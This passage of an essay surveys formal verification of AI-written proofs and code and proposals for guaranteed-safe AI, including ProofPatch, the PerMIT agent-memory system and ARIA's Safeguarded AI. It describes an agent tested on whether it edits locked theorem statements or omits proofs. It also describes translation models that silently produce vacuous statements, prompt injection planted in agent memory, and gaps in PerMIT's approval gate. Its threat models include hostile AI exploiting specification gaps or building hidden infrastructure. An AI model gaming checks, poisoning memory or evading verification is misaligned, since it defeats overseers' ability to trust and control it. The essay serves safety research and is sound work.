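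In OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail the four tests, but many have not yet undergone all four.

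*The Footprint Moved*, by the website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files prove. The site is small and AI agents did the reading, so these numbers are weak evidence about other projects, but the mistakes were of the kind Buzzard's first question is meant to catch.

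Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. If the Lean statement is faithful, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from that argument. Software usually has no written proof, so the main concern is whether the formal statement is right.

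### A sorting program that loses the list

The specification of a program can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone wants a verified sorting function and requires only that its output be in order. This function meets that specification:

```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

It returns an empty list whatever the input, and an empty list is in order. The proof takes one line and passes every kernel.

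One might add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. But if this means only that every number in one list also appears in the other, a function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] still passes, although it has lost a 2. The specification has to count how often each number occurs:

$$\text{sorted}(\text{sort}(l)) \;\wedge\; \forall v.\;\; \text{count}(v, \text{sort}(l)) = \text{count}(v, l)$$

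This leaves only one possible output for each list. It still allows a function that takes a year to sort a hundred numbers.

A specification can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A model had to translate a wrong step of algebra into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model produced this:

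```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) :
    3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here x is a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The theorem's assumption can therefore never hold, which makes the theorem vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even though the calculation is false. Every specially trained translation model tested on the benchmark made such silent corrections, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

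### Keeping reviews up to date with ProofPatch

Someone who has checked a statement against its intended meaning has done work that a later edit can undo. *ProofPatch*, which appeared in November 2026, stores such decisions and reopens them when a definition changes. Its main example is a function that forces a number x into the range from lo to hi:

```
before: clamp lo hi x = max lo (min hi x)
after:  clamp lo hi x = min hi (max lo x)
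```

One theorem says that the result never exceeds hi, provided that lo ≤ hi. A reviewer wants to know whether this condition is necessary. ProofPatch removes it and looks for a counterexample. It finds lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, where the original function returns 1, so the condition has to stay. The reviewer accepts the theorem, and ProofPatch records the decision with a fingerprint of the statement and of everything the statement depends on. For a theorem or definition d, the fingerprint is

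$$R(d) = H\big(F(d),\; \{(u, R(u)) : u \in D(d)\}\big)$$

where F(d) is the fingerprint of d alone, D(d) the set of definitions in the project that d uses, and H a function that condenses all this into a short code. Because each definition's fingerprint includes those of the definitions below it, a change at the bottom alters every fingerprint above it. ProofPatch leaves out the proofs of theorems, since the kernel checks those.

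Suppose a colleague or an AI agent rewrites `clamp` as in the second line above. The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but with lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the old one returns 5 and the new one returns 0. Every proof in the file still checks. ProofPatch blocks the edit because the reviewer had locked the definition, and it reopens six of the seven stored decisions. Some of those decisions concern theorems about another function, `score`, and the statements of these theorems depend on `clamp` without mentioning it.

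The researchers tested this on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions of files in Mathlib, with an artificial review decision for each of 12,898 theorems:

| What the method compares | Decisions reopened | Reopened needlessly | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the theorem's statement | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Text of the whole file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| Text of everything the statement names, with its context | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
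| ProofPatch's fingerprints | 118 | 0 | 0 |

ProofPatch's two zeros follow from how the researchers defined a change. They counted a change as real if Lean's kernel could not confirm by computation that the old and new versions were equal, and ProofPatch applies the same test. Of the 118 reopened decisions, 27 came from the Mathlib edit that altered a definition behind 26 theorem statements. The new definition is provably equal to the old one, so these theorems state the same facts as before, and reviewing them again would have been unnecessary. Even so, 118 decisions are far fewer to revisit than 1,831.

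ProofPatch can also look for signs that a statement was wrong from the start, by searching for a counterexample, testing whether the assumptions contradict each other, as in the 3ˣ = 5 example, and checking whether each assumption is needed. On 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their informal versions, it found a counterexample or contradiction in 47, of which 45 were unfaithful. Counting unnecessary assumptions as well raised this to 85 flagged statements, of which 75 were unfaithful. These tests found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. The incomplete sorting specification would probably pass too, because the theorem about the empty list is true and has no assumptions to test.

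A language model acting as a judge found 87% of the unfaithful statements, but it was much less reliable on graduate-level mathematics, where it flagged 78 statements, only 40 of them correctly. ProofPatch's tests flagged eight statements there, seven of them correctly.

Finally, the researchers ran the model Qwen3.5-122B as an agent 344 times. In 200 of these runs, they first altered a theorem, in most cases making it false, then locked the statement and asked the agent to prove it. The agent often gave up or wrote code that did not compile. ProofPatch accepted no file in which the agent had changed a locked statement or left out a proof. However, only 13 runs produced such a file, so the other 331 did not test whether ProofPatch would refuse one.

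### Kleppmann's case for cheap proofs

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. The seL4 proof took about half a day of work per line of code, and in most software the bugs cost less than such a proof would. He argues that if AI makes proofs cheap, verification will become worthwhile for many more programs. He also considers language models well suited to the task, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write. The difficulty would then be writing the specification and knowing whether the proved properties are the ones that matter.

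Kleppmann considers this progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, as the seL4 project showed. Kleppmann also expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and calls the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. Eventually, people might not need to read AI-written code.

Kleppmann also describes the proof checker as a small, verified program that an invalid proof could hardly get past. The Collatz proof showed that this was too optimistic about Lean at the time, though con-leche has since brought Lean closer to that description. Kleppmann's claim about translation has held up less well. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Of the translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

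### Objections to the word "verified"

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and benefits if customers believe that AI-written proofs need experts. But the studies they cite come from other researchers. They also accept that AI-written formal models are good at finding bugs, and mention that Claude found enough problems in one of Anthropic's software kits for 16 sets of fixes. However, they dispute that such an exercise shows the code is correct.

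Part of their objection is that the proof may be about a different program. If a model reads the code and writes its own formal description, the proof covers only that description. In one test, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database for distributed systems, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on agreement with the code.

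Tolmach and Klaus recommend a translator that follows fixed rules, because fixing one faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. It takes less work to run the program and the formal description on the same random inputs and compare the results, as Anthropic did for its Python interpreter. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for Signal, don't require a language model to describe the program. But none of these methods helps if the specification is too weak.

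Keles agrees with Kleppmann that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but objects to calling whole programs verified and thinks that people can't easily check the results. When testing finds a bug, anyone can read the report and reproduce the problem. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a mistake in a definition, a model or the prover can undermine it without leaving anything as easy to inspect. When proofs took years, readers could assume that experts hadn't spent that long on a trivial property. Other researchers also reviewed the results and built on them, but people still found bugs in verified systems. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, which is far more than this kind of review can handle.

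Keles therefore wants every such announcement to list what the proof covers and what it takes for granted, as Anthropic did with the assumptions in its RISC-V model. This would help readers compare results, though someone still has to judge whether the listed properties are enough. A database can have a precise specification, but for some software, such as user interfaces, no list could be complete. Keles compares a user interface to a car seat. No formula defines a good one, so designers rely on guidelines, user demands and taste.

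## How far these proofs serve guaranteed-safe AI

If no formula defines a good user interface, it will be even harder to find one for a harmless AI system. Some AI safety researchers want to try anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict standards. They don't think testing can provide one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

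### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal for guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within that model.

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. If h is the current level, a the amount pumped in during the next minute and d the amount that drains out, a simple world model is

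$$h' = h + a - d, \qquad 0 \le d \le 3$$

The specification is that h′ never exceeds 100. Nobody knows d in advance, so the proof has to cover every value from 0 to 3. The worst case is d = 0, so a must be at most 100 − h. An ordinary program can check each of the network's proposals against this limit and keep the pump off if a proposal exceeds it, without anyone having to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly, by allowing for a range of possible actions instead of trying to predict one.

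Now suppose the tank has no lid. Rain can make it overflow even with the pump off. The proof is still valid, but the world model doesn't include rain.

A guarantee can allow for such errors if someone can say how likely they are. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With one step a minute and ε at one in a thousand, this gives only 24% for a day. With ε at one in a million, it gives 99.9% for a day and 59% for a year. The value of ε has to come from knowledge of the real tank, not from the proof.

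Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and a machine-checked proof is at level 9. World models range from no model, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully audited, to models derived formally from the laws of physics.

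Automated proof writing supplies the verifier's proof. Dalrymple and colleagues cited HyperTree Proof Search and Baldur among the work that could make such proofs much easier, and proofs about ordinary software have become much easier. But the Signal proofs also needed models of the processor and the attacker, which correspond to the world model, and people had to review every specification. AI can also draft models and specifications, suggest objections to them or find cases where two drafts differ, but a proof assistant can't check whether a draft describes the real world.

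### What people can specify

How much a proof helps therefore depends on how exactly people can state the property they want:

| What to verify | What a specification can state | What is hard to state or model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety of a library | No access outside permitted memory | Whether the library's answers are right |
| Isolation in an operating system kernel | Which program may read or change which memory | Leaks through timing or faulty hardware |
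| An AI agent's tools and memory | Which data may reach which tool, and with whose approval | Whether an approved action is a good idea |
| A neural network's behaviour | The right output for a narrow task | "Never give harmful advice" |
| Effects in the physical world | Limits such as "no collision" | Everything that could cause one |

Claude's no-crash proofs belong in the first row, where one rule fits every program. Proving that a neural network behaves correctly is much harder, although it is possible in small cases. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. A program extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and because everyone agrees on what addition is, the researchers could prove in Dafny that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

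Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a specification would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. Using a measurable substitute for harm is also risky, because a system that optimises strongly for the substitute may find advice that scores as harmless but still does harm.

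A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For a self-driving car, a formula can define a collision even though no formula defines what a pedestrian looks like to the car's camera. The difficulty is then in writing the world model, which has to describe how often the camera misses a pedestrian and what the car does next.

### PerMIT's rules for an agent's memory

AI agents increasingly keep a memory between sessions. A web page can plant an instruction in that memory that takes effect weeks later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system designed to stop such attacks, with two theorems about it that Lean has checked.

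In PerMIT, the agent that plans and calls tools can't directly read text from outside sources. It receives a handle, a label that stands for the text, while a second model with no access to tools reads the text. Before the agent can read the text or pass it to a sensitive tool, a person or a language model must approve it. The system shows this reviewer the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

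By the theorem on actions, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or text the user approved, character for character, for that tool. If a web page contains an attacker's email address, the agent can't send a message there unless the user typed the address or approved it for the email tool.

The theorem on reasoning compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input, the same starting conditions and the same random choices, but with different untrusted text. With D for everything the system displays to the user, including the decisions at the gate, and B for the agent's operations, tool calls and replies, it states that

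$$D(\rho_1) = D(\rho_2) \;\rightarrow\; B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the system displays. Both theorems hold for any agent, however it reasons, because they concern the interface between the agent and its memory. Like the limit on the pump, PerMIT thereby avoids modelling a neural network.

The theorems allow more than a user might expect. An approval applies to a particular text and tool, whatever the purpose, the time or the other arguments of the call. Suppose a user approves a newsletter's address for the email tool, and another day types the name of a file containing a tax return. If the agent later emails the tax return to the newsletter, both arguments are authorised, although nobody agreed to the combination.

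"Trusted" also refers only to where a text came from and who approved it. Both theorems still hold if someone at the gate approves a false claim, or an address with one letter swapped for a lookalike. Jiang and colleagues tested the gate separately, with language models making the decisions, and no attacks succeeded on the Trojan Hippo benchmark. New attacks may do better, since this is a test result rather than a proof.

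The proofs also hold only if the system labels each text with its true source, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. They cover only runs that follow the interface's rules, so a bug in the surrounding program could let untrusted text through without contradicting either theorem. PerMIT can share memory between users, who may skip the gate for an entry once enough others have approved it. Lean has checked only the single-user core, and readers have to request the Lean files.

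Even with these limits, PerMIT's theorems cover runs of any length, which is unusual for AI agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, was demonstrably used in real products. The guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to agents completing their tasks safely.

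### The argument for provably safe systems

PerMIT makes no assumption about the agent's intentions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Since checking a proof requires no trust in whoever wrote it, people could use an untrusted AI's designs if each came with a proof that it obeys rules people have set. Where no proof of safety exists, they expect a hostile AI to find the weakness. They conclude that proof is the only path to guaranteed-safe AGI.

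Software would carry its proof, and computer chips would run only software that had one. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any of these points. The finished systems would mostly be ordinary programs. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms and proofs, but Tegmark and Omohundro consider the networks themselves too messy to verify.

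People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps, and both have since become much easier. They also call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This seems optimistic, since such a rule has to define every way into the computer and what counts as access when someone has stolen a password.

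The argument also relies on the words "provably impossible", but a proof shows only that something can't happen in a mathematical model of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware as well, down to the physics of its components.

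### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs can reach that far into the physical world. Engineers formally verified that software bugs would not make the Perseverance lander fail on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By these rough figures, perfect software would reduce a 50% risk of failure to 40%.

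Biological threats are harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements, and a scan of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

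Another objection is that it can be hard or impossible to check that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. A buyer can't easily establish that a DNA synthesiser matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't find out which program is answering. Dickson therefore expects any such guarantee to require continual physical inspections.

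Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every way things might go wrong, while a plan only has to succeed in the circumstances that actually arise. The AI's own model might also be unreadable to people. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that formal tools can analyse, with a measurable error. That error could give a value for ε, at least in situations like those where it was measured.

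In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that has judged it safe, and erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with the machine. The synthesiser then wouldn't have to predict what a sequence does to a body, which makes the property much easier to specify. People would still have to judge which sequences are harmful, but the proof could make their decision harder to evade.

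Omohundro also pointed out that proving something about a physical system doesn't always require simulating it. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy E. With m for its mass, v for its speed, k for the stiffness of the spring and x for the distance from the resting point,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 = E \quad\text{so}\quad |x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$$

This limits how far the weight can ever move, and the limit can be found without calculating the weight's path. Another commenter doubted that a large neural network obeys such a simple law. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, and suggested constraining the system and proving that it stays within the constraints.

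They disagreed more sharply about bridges. Omohundro argued that engineers build reliable bridges by following design rules, and that Lean could check whether an AI's design follows them. A commenter objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that an AI aiming for a collapse could search for a design that meets every rule and still falls. Omohundro conceded that current practice wouldn't withstand such an adversary, and said that proofs would have to cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Someone would then have to describe those attacks, which raises Dickson's modelling problem again.

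Verification also has theoretical limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed, finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents. These results barely weaken Omohundro's position, because a verifier can still check individual cases and developers can design programs to be verifiable. However, a strict gatekeeper will sometimes reject a safe program or action.

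Dickson expected AI to provide major help against the most serious threats only once superintelligence arrived, if at all. Major help with proofs about software came much sooner. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling and specification, and the recent proofs are little evidence against them, because processors follow published designs, unlike the physical world.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Omohundro described the immediate aim as protecting infrastructure from AI-driven attacks, and Dickson also supports verifying the code that runs power plants and waterworks. They differ on how much of the danger this would remove. When a commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software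 but doesn't regard it as a substitute for AI safety work.

### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple designed it around a gatekeeper, an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control what other AI systems may do. The original 2024 plan had three strands: mathematical tools, AI trained to use them, and applications such as energy grids and clinical trials.

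ARIA cancelled the second strand in late 2025, shortly before applications for £18 million of funding were due to close, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had wanted the programme to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

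Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity also has a precedent in an earlier US military programme, where verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

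ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's funding page, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks each verified system. These attacks usefully supplement the proofs, because a successful one would expose a false assumption in the proof.

The programme has moved its main demonstrations from energy grids and clinical trials to software, where specifications are easier to write, though none of the stated reasons is that world models proved impossible. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme develops ways for people to audit them.

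Work on physical systems continues in the theory projects, where one approach is to train a neural network to find a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state of a system. Suppose V starts at or below some limit c, never increases from one step to the next, and exceeds c in every unsafe state. Then the system can never reach an unsafe state. Finding V may be very hard, but checking these conditions is much easier, and the check doesn't depend on how the network found V. As with the spring, V shows which states the system can't reach, without predicting its path. For a power grid, the condition that V never increases has to hold for every change in supply and demand that the world model allows, and the world model has to allow every change that can really happen.

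The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann leaves open whether it will fund another round of applications before then, and whether frontier models will remain steerable enough to rely on for this work through 2030.
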